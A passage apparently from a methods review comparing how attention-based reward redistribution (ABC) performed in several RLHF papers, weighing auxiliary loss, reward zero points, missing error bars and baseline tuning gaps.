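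The extra loss on supervised examples in Li and colleagues' runs could also have hurt ABC's results. ABC usually makes advantages smaller, so unless the program whitens them, this loss has more influence and keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Consistent with this, ABC's score on Nectar with LLaMA fell between those of the starting model and the sparse reward. With LLaMA3, however, GPT-4 preferred the starting model's answers to ABC's by 52.5 to 28.0 percent. ABC had clearly made that policy worse, which weak updates alone would not do.

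The reward model's zero point may also have contributed. ABC multiplies the response score by attention shares, so a negative score makes every token's reward negative and can favour stopping early. LLaMA started at −1.845 on Nectar, while the OpenLLaMA model started at 5.40 in Koo and colleagues' dialogue task. But LLaMA3 started at 2.513 on Nectar and ABC still lost, so the zero point can't be the whole explanation.

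Li and colleagues set lambda to 0.95, but the other three papers do not list it, so it could differ too. Neither Li and colleagues nor Koo and colleagues give error bars for their scores. ABC's deficits of 1.9 and 1.5 points on Nectar are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain both. Its 0.07-point gain on UltraFeedback could easily be noise.

Differences in tuning may affect scores by more than many of the reported gains. Koo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues trained the same OpenLLaMA model on the same dialogue dataset with the same reward model. With the sparse reward, Koo and colleagues got a test score of 5.94, and Cao and colleagues got 6.93. Some of that gap may come from different test prompts or response lengths, but Cao and colleagues' sparse-reward baseline outscored every redistribution method that Koo and colleagues tried, including their best learned mixture, which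 scored 6.58.
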